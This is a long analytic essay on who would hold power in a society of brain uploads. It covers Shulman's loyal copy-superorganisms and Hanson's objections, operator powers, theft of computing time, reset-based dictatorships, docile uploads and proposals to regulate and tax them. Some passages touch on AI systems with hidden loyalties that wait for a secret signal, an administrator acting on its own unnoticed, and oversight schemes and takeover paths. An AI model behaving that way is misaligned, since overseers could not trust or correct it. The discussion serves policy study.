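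The outcome would depend on whose saved state the government used and who was allowed to replace it. Suppose the biological humans of a city choose an honest officer, test thousands of her copies and put a million on the streets. A would-be dictator could not slowly win them over with promotions and favors, because the officers would restart from the saved state each day and would not remember them. But he would command the whole force by morning if he replaced the saved state overnight with one loyal to him.

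Even an honest police force could cause trouble later, because its officers would keep the convictions they had on the day of the snapshot. If the citizens lawfully amended their constitution 20 years later in a way that would have shocked the original officer, her copies might refuse to enforce the change. Their refusal could take away the citizens' power to reverse earlier decisions, which is part of decisional control.

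Shulman proposes a way for superorganisms to verify treaties. Two countries that distrust each other might want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither would let the other's inspectors roam through its laboratories. If each country's government consisted of copies from its own superorganism, they could form joint inspection teams with members from both. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering, and all its members would see the same sensor feeds. Any member could raise an alarm without the others' consent. Messages to the outside would have to be public and too short to carry a hidden message. The program would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so they would forget any military secrets they had seen.

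Hanson describes a smaller version of the same idea in *The Age of Em*, in which short-lived police copies study private information and report only violations of the law. Copies like these would have an advantage over human inspectors, who can't be made to forget a missile site. But both countries would have to trust the program and the chips it runs on.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Shulman described how hard it is to establish that kind of trust in AI systems. He said a buyer today would find it very difficult to be sure that a system from another country had the loyalties its maker claimed, because it might behave normally until it received a secret signal. He noted that Russia and China cannot find every flaw in large software such as Windows. He thought the problem would be fairly easy once all parties had mastered the technology and could build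 their own systems, and hardest while one party was well ahead. Joint teams would partly avoid the problem, because each country would supply inspectors it had tested itself. But the country that was behind might still be unable to check the shared program.

### From treaties to a singleton

If two superorganisms could enforce a treaty in this way, so could twenty, and Shulman thinks the arrangement could grow into a singleton. Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a single upload that had made itself vastly more intelligent.

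Uploads would have a strong reason to want a singleton. Under intense competition, a group that fell slightly behind might no longer be able to pay for its hardware, so it would be tempted to try alterations that raised output but risked insanity or changed values. If one group took the risk and succeeded, the others would have to follow. Shulman worries that this could end in a population that earlier humans and uploads would both have thought worthless. A singleton could forbid the dangerous experiments and enforce the ban everywhere.

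Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that a whole civilization would depend on one government. When a state goes bad today, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live. Under a singleton there would be no other states to do this, and good enough surveillance might make a bad one permanent. Shulman thinks superorganisms make a singleton with objectionable values more likely but endless competition less likely, and he accepts that trade-off.

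On Shulman's account, superorganisms emerge from competition and then end it. This could be bad for biological humans, because by then selection might already have given the superorganisms values that most people today would dislike, and the singleton would preserve those values.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 blog post, Hanson says that groups of uploads might be somewhat larger than today's organizations but denies that they would grow to cover the world. He points out that evolution and human organizations both enforce shared values mostly on a small scale. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species do, and the members of a firm agree more than the citizens of a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values can take a lot of effort. Shared values don't guarantee coordination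 either. Two copies who both want to save a city may still disagree about whether to prepare for a flood or a fire.

He also objects that short-lived copies would lose what they learn. If one copy spends a year running a port and another spends it running a hospital, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both sets of skills. A group that started every copy from the same saved state would have to use the upload that was best on average across jobs, which might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

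Shulman's method allows some specialization, because the group can take a new snapshot after a copy has learned its trade. But the group would have to choose between letting its members learn and keeping them the same, because a surgeon might need five years of experience before the snapshot, and her values could change in that time. A superorganism with 10,000 occupations would need about 10,000 saved states, each of which would have its own history and need its own loyalty tests.

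Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains of a superorganism at lower cost. Before making a copy, an upload would agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Farmers have long lived with something similar, since those who couldn't get enough food from their land starved. Uploads would already need courts to protect them from other clans, so applying the same rules within a clan would add little expense. Accepting such a deal also takes a less unusual personality than devotion to a superorganism does.

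In *The Age of Em*, Hanson moves some way toward Shulman's view. He thinks uploads would trust their clans more than people today trust their families, and that strong central rulers would be more feasible, partly because they could put short-lived copies of themselves in positions of trust. But he still expects about 1,000 leading clans, whose shifting coalitions would dominate the politics of cities and firms, which would need strong rules against clan nepotism. The difference matters to biological humans because a thousand rival clans would need courts that could also protect human property, while a single superorganism could settle its affairs internally and leave humans with whatever rights it chose to grant.

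Shulman has shown how restarting copies from a tested state could make labor cheaper and more loyal, which would give rivals a reason to do the same. But one group could absorb all the others only if this advantage kept increasing as the group grew, which Shulman has not shown. Hanson gives good reasons to think it wouldn't, though his examples from evolution and business are weaker evidence because no species or firm has ever been able to restart its members this way.

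Hanson's objection about learning is also weakest for the jobs that matter most to political power. A research group that forgot everything each night would soon fall behind, but a prison guard or riot officer can do much of the job without remembering last week. A government might hire ordinary uploads for most work and fill its security forces with identical copies. Contracts are also little help between countries that recognize no common court. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams for that case, which Hanson's reply doesn't discuss.

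### Choosing the first uploads

In Shulman's view, biological humans could influence the result mainly by choosing the first uploads carefully, testing them and shaping their character. If superorganisms grow from a few early people, it matters a great deal whether those people are kind. In an unregulated market, they would be chosen for other reasons. Hanson, for example, expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers.

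Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, discuss how a person might be selected for uploading. They think an upload would inevitably become superintelligent, a much stronger assumption than Shulman needs, and they compare the choice to deciding what sort of god to have. They reject a popular vote and instead draw on the methods used to select astronauts, judges and donors to the Human Genome Project.

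Their candidates would be volunteers aged 21 to 65, from many countries, who were compassionate, contented and averse to conflict. They should care about the welfare of all people and have little interest in power. The first round of selection would collect basic facts and a short essay from as many applicants as possible. The second would consist of personality tests, made long and tedious so that half-hearted applicants would drop out. The remaining candidates would then live together with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, which would make it harder for them to keep up an act.

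Feygin and colleagues would exclude people with significant brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. They would also exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. If possible, they would upload a team of AI safety researchers together, so that the others could restrain any member who turned dangerous. The team would work on safeguards for humanity.

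Parts of this plan fit uploading badly. Donors are promised lifelong care, but a scan that destroyed the brain would leave no living donor to care for. Someone averse to conflict might also be a poor choice for a police force that has to refuse a dictator's orders. Tests after uploading could reveal more than any interview, since researchers could put thousands of a candidate's copies through a simulated coup and see how many refused to obey.

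A good choice might not last, because traits that helped people in the past could become a handicap among uploads. A kind upload might refuse to run experiments that drove most of her copies mad, and so lose to a clan that ran them. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that the rise of intelligent life gives no strong reason to expect evolution to keep producing good results.

A head start would delay this. If the chosen clan makes up 99 percent of uploads and doubles every four weeks, a ruthless clan that starts with the other 1 percent and doubles every three weeks would catch up in about a year and a half. If the ruthless clan grew only a ninth faster than the chosen one, doubling every 3.6 weeks, it would need more than four and a half years. The chosen uploads could use that time to make rules for everyone who came later. But a participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online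 discussion of a book by Bostrom, argued that permanently stopping a lineage determined to multiply would probably take a singleton. People might then need the first uploads, chosen partly for their lack of interest in power, to take more power than any government has ever had.

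## The view that whoever runs the computers would rule

A superorganism with a billion loyal members would still need computers, and anyone who controlled those computers could switch it off. On this view, the operators would rule an upload society, whether they were companies, governments, rich families or other uploads. The argument comes mainly from philosophers who worry about how operators would treat uploads, and from computer security researchers.

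### What an operator can do

A government can imprison, torture or kill a biological human, but whoever operates the computer running an upload could do more. The operator could pause the upload for a year without its noticing, run it at a tenth of normal speed, read or edit its memories, or return it to a state saved before it had any complaints. The operator would also control everything it sees and hears. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Chomanski (2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an upload, or copy it without leaving a trace. He also quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who think the manager of a simulated world would have "godlike powers" over its inhabitants.

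Some of an operator's less noticeable powers, such as control over how fast an upload runs, could be the most useful in politics. Suppose an uploaded member of parliament opposes a bill that her operator wants, and the debate lasts 30 days. If the operator ran her at a tenth of normal speed, she would have only three days to read the bill and find allies, and the operator could blame the slowdown on a shortage of chips. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg asked in a 2013 talk whether uploads should have "time-rate rights", meaning a right to run fast enough to deal with the biological world.

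Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An upload with a single host is vulnerable in this sense because it depends on that host for its whole existence. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so it could be reduced by giving uploads other hosts to go to or by limiting what their present host is free to do.

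### What encryption and law could limit

Sandberg, in a passage Chomanski quotes, suggests giving uploads strict privacy and either ownership of the hardware they run on or legal protection for it. He adds that encryption and tamper-resistant hardware might help. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who worked mostly on encryption, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) that it is technically feasible to build computers "encrypted all the way down".

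There are two main ways to hide a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it, but this usually makes the work thousands of times slower. At a thousandfold slowdown, a copy that would otherwise cost $6 an hour would cost $6,000. Secure chips cost much less to use. They keep data scrambled everywhere except inside the processor, which the owner is not supposed to be able to read. But researchers with physical access to such chips have repeatedly extracted the keys, and the owner has physical access all the time.

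Even perfect encryption would leave the operator with several powers.

| Operator's power | What encryption or secure hardware could do | What the law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Read or edit the upload | Prevent it while the keys stay secret | Penalties for extracting keys |
| Copy it | Make the stolen file useless on other machines | A ban on keeping spare keys |
| Reset it | Let the upload check a counter held elsewhere | An independent keeper for the counter |
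| Change its surroundings | Expose forged messages, but not withheld ones | A guaranteed line to the outside |
| Slow it down | Let it compare its clock with an outside one | A minimum speed |
| Pause or delete it | Nothing | Notice, and backups with another host |

An operator who cannot read an upload's thoughts can still threaten to cut its power. The law could forbid this, but an upload cannot report a crime while it is paused. A court could instead require every upload to send it a signed message each hour, and dispatch an inspector when a message failed to arrive. An upload that owned its hardware would be safer still, though somebody else would probably own the building and the power supply.

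Much would also depend on whether the law treated uploads as property. Hanson advised against this in 1994. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), suggests that deleting an upload seems "at worst like property damage" if other copies exist, because someone can restore it from backup. He is discussing the morality of deletion, but a law based on the same idea would help an operator who wanted power. The operator could delete the leader of a strike, restore her from last month's backup with no memory of the strike, and pay compensation for the lost month.

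Feygin and colleagues raise the related questions of whether an upload would have to honor a contract that its biological original signed, and whether researchers could ethically terminate an upload that no longer saw the point of their project. If courts held uploads to such contracts, an operator could legally require an upload to obey without owning it, and a bad contract signed before a scan would bind every copy made from that scan.

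### If computing time is easy to steal

Laws about operators assume that the lawful operator controls the machine. Eckersley and Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the risks of uploading depend strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think uploading would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilize world politics if computing time were easy to steal.

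Enforceable property rights slow the growth of every clan. A clan that wants to double in size has to rent or buy twice as many computers, so its earnings limit its growth. Other people can also see it growing, and biological humans who own computers collect the rent. A clan that can steal computing time isn't limited by its earnings, and it can use each stolen machine to run another copy that steals more. If 1,000 uploaded hackers each stole enough computing time every week to run one more copy, and the copies did the same, there would be about a million of them after ten weeks.

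The possibility of theft would also make war more tempting. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, whereas an attacker who replaced a population of uploads and left the hardware intact could keep the production. Suppose a country runs 10 million uploads around the clock, each doing $8 worth of work an hour. An enemy that took over the data centers and filled them with its own copies would gain almost $2 billion a day, while bombing them would gain it nothing directly. The victim might lose its workforce, civil service and much of its army in one night, so a government that expected such an attack would have a reason to strike first.

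Bostrom and Shulman add that one flaw in widely used software could expose a whole population at once, so much of the expected damage might come from rare but enormous attacks. Threats of retaliation would be weaker if victims could not tell who had attacked them. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, says that when identical minds run on several systems, it becomes hard to say which is accountable for a decision (ORF 2026). A stolen copy of a general could give an order in the general's manner, using everything the general knew on the day of the theft.

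A thief could also take the uploads themselves. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson warned that if pirates stole even one copy of an upload, millions of copies might end up "tortured into working as slaves" in hidden places. He expected this risk to make uploads somewhat paranoid. They might prefer physical bodies whose skulls would self-destruct if anyone broke in, and they might avoid traveling as data if they lacked strong cryptography. In the summary of his later book, Hanson adds that mind theft would expose secrets and waste investments, although some uploads would let anyone copy and run them. Bostrom and Shulman compare such piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking.

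An upload who protects herself by staying in one armored body and refusing to travel as data gives up much of what makes uploads productive, and a clan that takes fewer precautions can undercut her.

Pirated copies might be hard to hide at first, but hiding them would get easier as uploads became cheaper. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, expects anyone planning destruction with uploads to stand out because of their power use and hardware purchases. That is reasonable while an upload needs 20,000 chips, which at 700 watts each would draw 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. But with electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, an upload that costs $6 an hour to run can draw at most 60 kilowatts, even if the hardware is free. That is about as much as 50 homes, and a pirate could run a copy in the back of a small factory.

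### Whether to develop uploading openly, and how soon

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect that people will be able to secure the computers that run uploads, in which case they think making the technology open would make it safer. They therefore favor open science and free software, but they caution that openness may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. Carboncopies expects early emulation to be open-source.

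A project could publish the program that runs uploads without publishing anyone's mind. That would let rival countries and companies run their own uploads, so no single project would get a long lead, and it would let uploads check what the program did to them. But a thief who stole an upload's saved state could then run it without having to steal the program too.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think that earlier uploading would broadly be safer, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If each upload needed 20,000 chips, a data center with a million chips could run 50. If neuroscientists succeeded only after computing had become a thousand times cheaper, the same money would be enough to run 50,000 on the first day. Less confidently, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, to increase the number of uploads at the start. This would presumably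 help because many people's scans would be ready when the first working model appeared, so one person's copies would be less likely to take all the early jobs.

Hanson had made a similar argument in 1994. If politics delayed uploading, computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the first few dozen uploads could run very fast from the start. They would gain experience before anyone else was uploaded, and billions of their copies might then fill almost every job. He concluded that delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal.

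There are good objections to hurrying. By Eckersley and Sandberg's own reasoning, uploading is dangerous if computers are insecure, and hurrying leaves less time to secure them. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that partial emulations would have to come before complete ones and would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. It is also partly too late to hurry. Since 2014, companies have filled data centers with AI chips, while neuroscientists still cannot emulate a worm, so uploading would now arrive in a world with far more computing ready to run it.

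### Fixing the rules from underneath

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that whoever set up a virtual environment could control the community inside it for a very long time. Its residents need not age or die, and the software could be written to keep particular things from changing, such as who is in power or which religion is dominant.

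He imagines a community of uploads that forms its own government, which then turns authoritarian and repeals basic rights. The leader gains access to the environment's code and rewrites it so that the program blocks anything about to remove the leader, or returns the community and everyone in it to an earlier state. If the residents spend six months planning an uprising, the program restores everyone on the morning it begins to the state they were in six months earlier, and nobody remembers the plan. The program can do this every time they plan another uprising, for as long as the computers run.

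Karnofsky finds this disturbing but notes that people could use the same method to keep any dictator from taking power, or to protect human rights permanently. He also says much would depend on the initial rules. If those rules let server owners run whatever they liked, including copies of other people, owners could force those copies to work, experiment on them or give them away. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that remove the will to reverse them.

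A leader who controls a server is still vulnerable to people outside it. Karnofsky points out that they could destroy, hack or alter the server, though this would be difficult if it were light-years away. On Earth, a ruler who rents space in a data center depends on its owner. Each reset would also erase what the members had learned, so a community that lived on its wages would eventually fall behind on the rent. Such a regime would need its own computers and power supply, or a great deal of wealth, to last.

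Biological humans couldn't be reset, so they would remember every failed uprising. But they might not be able to do much with that knowledge if they relied on the same uploads for their police or electricity.

### Docile uploads and their owners

Bryan Caplan thinks human ownership would work out well for humans. In his Econlib review, he asks why employers would not copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. He predicts that uploads would be "heavily selected for docility and pose no serious threat to mankind". In a later Econlib post, he says that biological humans will stay in charge of politics and business if the minds are "psychologically robot-like", and that the violent takeover he warned Hanson about is likely only if they are psychologically human-like.

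Caplan's view therefore depends mostly on whether employers would choose docile people and whether their copies would stay docile. Employers would have reasons to try, and they could test thousands of copies before choosing. But docility is a poor trait in some jobs. A docile security chief may not challenge a caller who claims to be the owner, and a docile engineer may not report that the owner's plan will fail. A worker who obeys whoever is in charge will also obey a thief who takes control, so Caplan's view also depends on computer security.

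Caplan himself doubts that the workers' lives would be pleasant on Hanson's assumptions. Modern employers avoid using pain because free workers would quit, but uploads could not quit. He notes that fear of execution if they failed powerfully motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. An owner who needed such threats would have frightened workers rather than docile ones, and would still face the danger that docility was supposed to remove. Bostrom and Shulman worry instead about workers who agree to everything. They warn that one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass, and that even informed consent would not reliably protect its members.

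If Caplan is right that uploads would be docile, humans would keep control, but perhaps only a very few of them. Suppose a country has 5 million biological adults, and five companies run 10 million obedient uploads who do the work, guard the buildings and maintain the power grid. The five chief executives could then impose almost any decision they agree on. Everyone else would have only the influence that the executives allow or that the law can enforce against the people who control the guards.

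One reader of Caplan's review asked whether a small group of owners would reap all the rewards. Another replied that if the owners refused to trade, everyone else would be no worse off than before, as if the owners lived in another solar system, and that if they did trade, everyone would gain. That reasoning is sound for trade between distant planets, but owners on the same planet would compete with everyone else for land and electricity, and they would command a workforce that could enforce their decisions.

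Caplan expects biological humans in general to own most of the wealth, which would be better than ownership by five people. But a retired teacher with shares in all five companies would have a claim on their profits and a vote at their annual meetings, without any access to the machines. If the managers decided to use the uploads for something else, she would have to rely on them to tell her.

The managers of a data center might have little direct access to its computers. Running the center is skilled work, so they would probably give it to uploads, or to AI systems if those were cheaper. An administrator running at ten times human speed would experience 70 days between weekly inspections, and it would write many of the records that the inspectors read. Anyone who could send convincing orders to a docile administrator would hold power, and an administrator that wasn't docile could start making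 its own decisions long before anyone noticed. The owners could still cut the electricity, but that would stop their income and perhaps the hospitals and waterworks that the uploads ran.

Owners could reduce this risk by splitting the administrators' powers. A data center might require three of five separate keyholders to approve any change to a saved state, with at least two of them biological humans. This rule would slow repairs and emergency responses, so competitors would be tempted to drop it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for AI police and military forces, which they think several groups in society should jointly supervise and control.

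### How ordinary people could share the power

A government could license operators, inspect them and punish abuse. Chomanski doubts this would work well, because the inspectors would also be imperfect people with power over uploads. He cites several studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He also doubts that voters would make the effort to find out how well a government was protecting uploads.

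He proposes competition instead. Uploads who earned money could pay private agencies to protect them, and switch to another agency if the first one failed. An agency would have a reason to look for mistreated uploads, because each would be a potential customer. It might find secret laboratories through their energy use. People could sign up with an agency before being uploaded. Alternatively, uploads could choose their citizenship, and countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

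A right to move between hosts would help uploads only if they could actually leave. Sending an upload's file to a new host is easy, but the old host must also delete its copy, and the upload cannot easily tell whether it has. The old host could keep its copy working after the upload leaves, or pause the upload before she asks to leave. The right to move therefore depends on secure hardware, or on an outside party that can inspect the old host.

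Protection also depends on money. If a copy earns $8 an hour and pays $6 for its hardware, a protection fee of 25 cents an hour takes an eighth of what is left. The uploads who most needed protection would be least able to afford it. Uploads might also have few hosts to choose from. As long as each upload needed thousands of chips, only governments and large companies could host one. If uploads became cheaper to run, there could be many more hosts, but pirates could also hide more easily.

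Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to govern what happened on any hardware that could run uploads, including privately owned computers. But encryption that hid an upload from the computer's operator would also hide a stolen copy from the police. They propose digital inspectors that forget what they have seen, like those in Shulman's treaty teams. Somebody would still have to run the inspectors, and whoever did could get into every computer in the country.

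Public ownership could give voters some say over the hosts. Having one government agency host everybody would be dangerous, because a ruling party could pause its opponents. Cities, courts and trade unions could instead run separate public hosts, each keeping backups of uploads that lived on the others. If one operator deleted an upload, another could then restore it.

Competition among hosts might improve life for uploads without giving biological humans any influence, because biological humans would not be the hosts' customers. To have influence, they would need votes on how public hosts were run or substantial shares in private ones, and some way to check that the people and uploads running the machines were following their instructions.

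## The view that law and democratic government can keep people in charge

Voters could have a say over the computers only if their government could make and enforce rules for operators. James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, thinks democratic governments could do this and much more. His book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) called Hanson's upload economy a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected on a transhumanist mailing list in March 2006, and the two argued there into April. The transcript, Hanson and Hughes (2006), is mostly about which laws could change the outcome and what it would take to enforce them.

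### Hughes's case

Hughes complains that Hanson treats falling wages, and selection for people who will accept them, as if voters could not prevent either. Employers already prefer workers who put in long hours, stay loyal and never organize, but governments have still outlawed serfdom and company towns. Hughes thinks legislators could also cap the working week at 50 hours, ban drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and require uploads to spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on themselves.

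He would tax the wealthy, whether biological or uploaded, and pay everyone a basic income. He would also limit copying, because he thinks the right to reproduce has to be balanced against other rights and that people who don't exist yet have no rights. If the economy started doubling every couple of weeks, he would want strong regulation to slow it down, since he considers such rapid change "both dangerous and anti-democratic". An economy growing at that pace would expand about 8,000-fold in the six months a parliament might spend on a bill.

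Owning shares would not be enough for Hughes. He had money in mutual funds but still felt that "unaccountable elites" were determining his future, and a rise in share prices would not give him more control over it.

Some of these rules would need rewriting for uploads. An upload running at ten times human speed could experience 500 hours of work in 50 hours of clock time. Inspectors would have to count the hours it experienced, so they would need to know how fast it ran. The 30 percent rule would not reduce an ordinary upload's working time if sleep counted as time for itself, but it would reduce a superorganism's output. In the earlier illustration, restarting workers at their peak around the clock got nearly three times as much work out of the same hardware. With 30 percent of the time set aside, it would get only twice as much.

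### What higher wages would cost

Hanson replied that he had not argued against regulation. He said economists usually begin with a lightly regulated model because it is the simplest, then add policies to see what changes. But he thought a law that raised upload wages far above the cost of making an upload would prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing, and that Hughes was overlooking this.

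The standard production model used earlier, which gives labor a weight of 0.6, supports him. With capital and technology fixed, raising the wage by a factor of k requires shrinking the workforce by a factor of k^2.5, which cuts output by a factor of k^1.5.

| Wage, compared with no regulation | Workforce that remains | Output that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18% | 35% |
| 5 times | 1.8% | 9% |
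| 10 times | 0.3% | 3% |

Hughes accepts that his rules would mean fewer uploads. He compares the rules to the laws that sent children to school instead of to fields and factories, which also gave parents less economic reason to have children. Hanson thinks it is good to create someone whose life is worth living, so preventing billions of such lives counts against the policy, though not decisively. Hughes disagrees because he thinks nobody owes anything to people who will never exist.

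Biological humans who wanted to stay in charge would probably welcome a smaller upload population. They could limit copying directly, without needing high upload wages to keep the population down. But they would still lose the output that more uploads would have produced, which would matter if another country had no limit.

### Taxes, and who counts as poor

Hanson has long preferred taxing uploads to banning them. When Hughes called for redistribution, Hanson asked three times whom Hughes would take from and whom he would give to. Suppose a biological human has $24,000 a year and needs $20,000 to live, while a copy has $1,000 and needs $500. The copy is much poorer in dollars, but the human is closer to going hungry. If the copy belongs to a clan of a million, the clan's income is $1 billion. Hanson adds that the poorest of all might be the uploads the law never allowed to exist.

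Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you." When pressed, he admitted that he didn't know whether to treat a clan as one very rich individual or a huge number of very poor ones, and he suggested a legislature with two chambers to represent both. Hanson leaned toward treating copies separately. He also thought biological humans who refused to become uploads would have a weaker claim to help, because uploads are cheaper to support. Hughes largely agreed with the last point, which is surprising because he defends a basic income. Weakening that claim could pressure poor people to accept a scan that kills them.

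A government that wanted biological humans to stay independent could tax uploads without deciding who was poorest. In the country with 5 million biological adults and 10 million uploads working around the clock, a tax of $1 per hour of upload work would raise about $88 billion a year, or about $17,500 for each biological adult.

If uploads received the same basic income, it would come to about $5,800 each. That might be acceptable until the cost of running an upload fell to, say, $2,000 a year. Anyone could then make copies that did no work and lived on the payment, and the copies would multiply until the payment was close to $2,000. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) also concludes that if copying is unrestricted, an equal stipend has to fall below what a biological human needs to survive. Sharing the money according to who benefits most wouldn't help, because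 the same sum might buy a year of life for an upload and a day for a human.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest issuing a limited number of permits for new copies, or requiring anyone who makes a copy to post a bond large enough to support the copy. At 5 percent interest, a bond that paid $6 an hour forever would cost about $1 million, which would discourage most copying. But if the economy doubled every month and investments grew with it, about $6,300 would be enough. A bond would therefore restrain copying least when the population was growing fastest, and a fixed number of permits would be safer. They also think that a basic income for biological humans would require limits on reproduction only in the very long run, but that one that included digital minds would require them almost at once.

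The tax could be small if uploads made the economy enormous. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans with giving humans 0.01 percent and the rest to digital minds who gain more from them. They think the second arrangement might be at least 90 percent as good from an ordinary human point of view, because there would be so much wealth. A tax that low would give few people a reason to cheat, but it would also leave humans dependent on whoever collected it.

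### Whether anyone could enforce the rules

Hanson also argued against Hughes that the further a rule moves people from what they would otherwise do, the more they gain by breaking it and the harsher the monitoring has to be. He found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages more than tenfold, so a wage that would otherwise be $1 a year would reach about $10 at most.

In Hanson's example, an upload costs $1 a year to run, the legal wage is $100 a year, and an upload called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year, while running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies presumably wouldn't complain, so to catch John, Hanson says, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product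 needed.

The example doesn't show that tenfold is the limit. If the fine were $5 million, John would save $990,000 a year by cheating, so a 20 percent chance of being caught each year would be enough to deter him. At a legal wage of $10, he would save $90,000, and a chance of just under 2 percent would be enough. The necessary monitoring increases steadily with the wage. How high a government could push the wage would depend on how well it could find hidden computers, which Hanson doesn't estimate.

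John's copies might also be less reliable than he hopes. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of reporting him in a given year, the chance that at least one would report him that year would be 63 percent. A reward for informers would raise that chance. John could protect himself by restarting the copies from the same saved state every morning, before any of them had time to resent him, and by cutting their connection to the outside.

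Hughes answered that people already evade minimum wage laws by paying in cash, and that slavery still exists in many countries, but nobody concludes that governments should give up on labor law. He said governments should enforce it better, and that in a democracy the limits on enforcement are how much people will pay for it and how much intrusion they will tolerate.

Hughes used his own driving as an example. He broke the speed limit every day on the way to work in Connecticut and had received two tickets in ten years, because catching everyone would take far more police than the state could afford. Automatic detection would make enforcement cheap, and voters would then have to decide whether they really wanted the limit. They might raise it to 80 miles an hour, or keep it and collect the fines. Hughes expected technology to make policing uploads cheaper in the same way.

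He is probably right about the cost. But inspectors looking for uploads would have to see inside private computers, and many people who accept speed cameras on public roads would object to that. Hughes conceded that democracies can destroy liberties and unwisely spend huge sums on law enforcement, and gave the recent American campaign against terrorism as an example.

Many uploads might also regard the law as unjust. The novelist David Brin, who commented on the exchange, expected uploads to consider copying moral and to think it immoral for the owners of the computers to prevent it. That could make the law harder to enforce, since a government can enforce a speed limit partly because most drivers think there should be one.

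### Consent to scanning

Rules about wages and taxes would apply once uploads were working, but a government could also try to control the process from the start, beginning with who gets scanned. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, examines how ethical concerns should shape policy on developing the technology. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, a report on his paper, compares a scan that destroys the brain to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, also draws a parallel with euthanasia. Countries that allow assisted dying already have doctors and courts that check whether a patient has freely consented. Those doctors and courts could check separately whether someone had agreed to be scanned, run and copied.

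The easiest way around such a rule would be a contract that a frightened person signs without reading. *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (Marinotti and Lubin, 2021) examines the television comedy *Upload*, in which a dying man on a hospital gurney accepts a company's terms of service and gives up his legal personhood, and with it the ability to own property or make contracts. Marinotti and Lubin, both legal scholars, think current California law would uphold those terms. Courts there can void a standard contract for unequal bargaining power only if the result is also overly harsh or one-sided, and a court that didn't regard the upload as a person would not count what happened to it as harsh.

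Muzyka calls the status of the uploaded entity the main legal issue. In the series *Upload*, for example, activists campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded but neglect the rights people would have afterward. Rothblatt (2025) suggests that a revived version of someone declared legally dead could count as a new person. That new person might not be bound by the contract signed on the gurney, but might also have no claim to the dead person's house or citizenship.

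Consent would be hardest to check for people who were already dead. In his 1994 Extropy essay, Hanson guessed that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if permission to dissect their brains was easier to get. He advised them to give explicit permission in advance. But someone who agreed in 1994 to be revived is unlikely to have considered being copied a million times.

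### Licenses for scanners

Governments could license the laboratories, but Chomanski expects interest groups to capture the licensing body if the licenses bring money or prestige. He also thinks a ban could lead to black markets run by unscrupulous people.

A health ministry could probably find most brain-scanning laboratories as long as scanning still took many microscopes and a large staff. It would have more trouble with copies, because a laboratory needs to scan a person only once. Licensing laboratories would therefore limit how many people are uploaded, but not how many copies of them are made. If one file leaked, anyone with the computers to do it could run enough copies to populate a city without any scanning equipment.

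Licenses could still make laboratories pay for their mistakes. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged uploads whom "we have a duty to take care of". He warned in Gizmodo that some might have rights but be unable to express their wishes. Before each scan, a regulator could require the laboratory to set aside money for the care of any damaged uploads. A laboratory could evade this by deleting the failures and reporting only the successes, so inspectors would have to see the raw scans as well as the finished uploads.

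### A register of copies

A register could list every running upload, the person it came from, when it split from its parent and where it runs. Courts would need this information for ordinary cases. Sandberg asks whether both copies are bound by a contract their original signed, whether a marriage survives copying, and whether every copy is guilty of a crime the original committed before the copying. Judges can't answer these questions without knowing whether the copy was made before or after the contract, marriage or crime.

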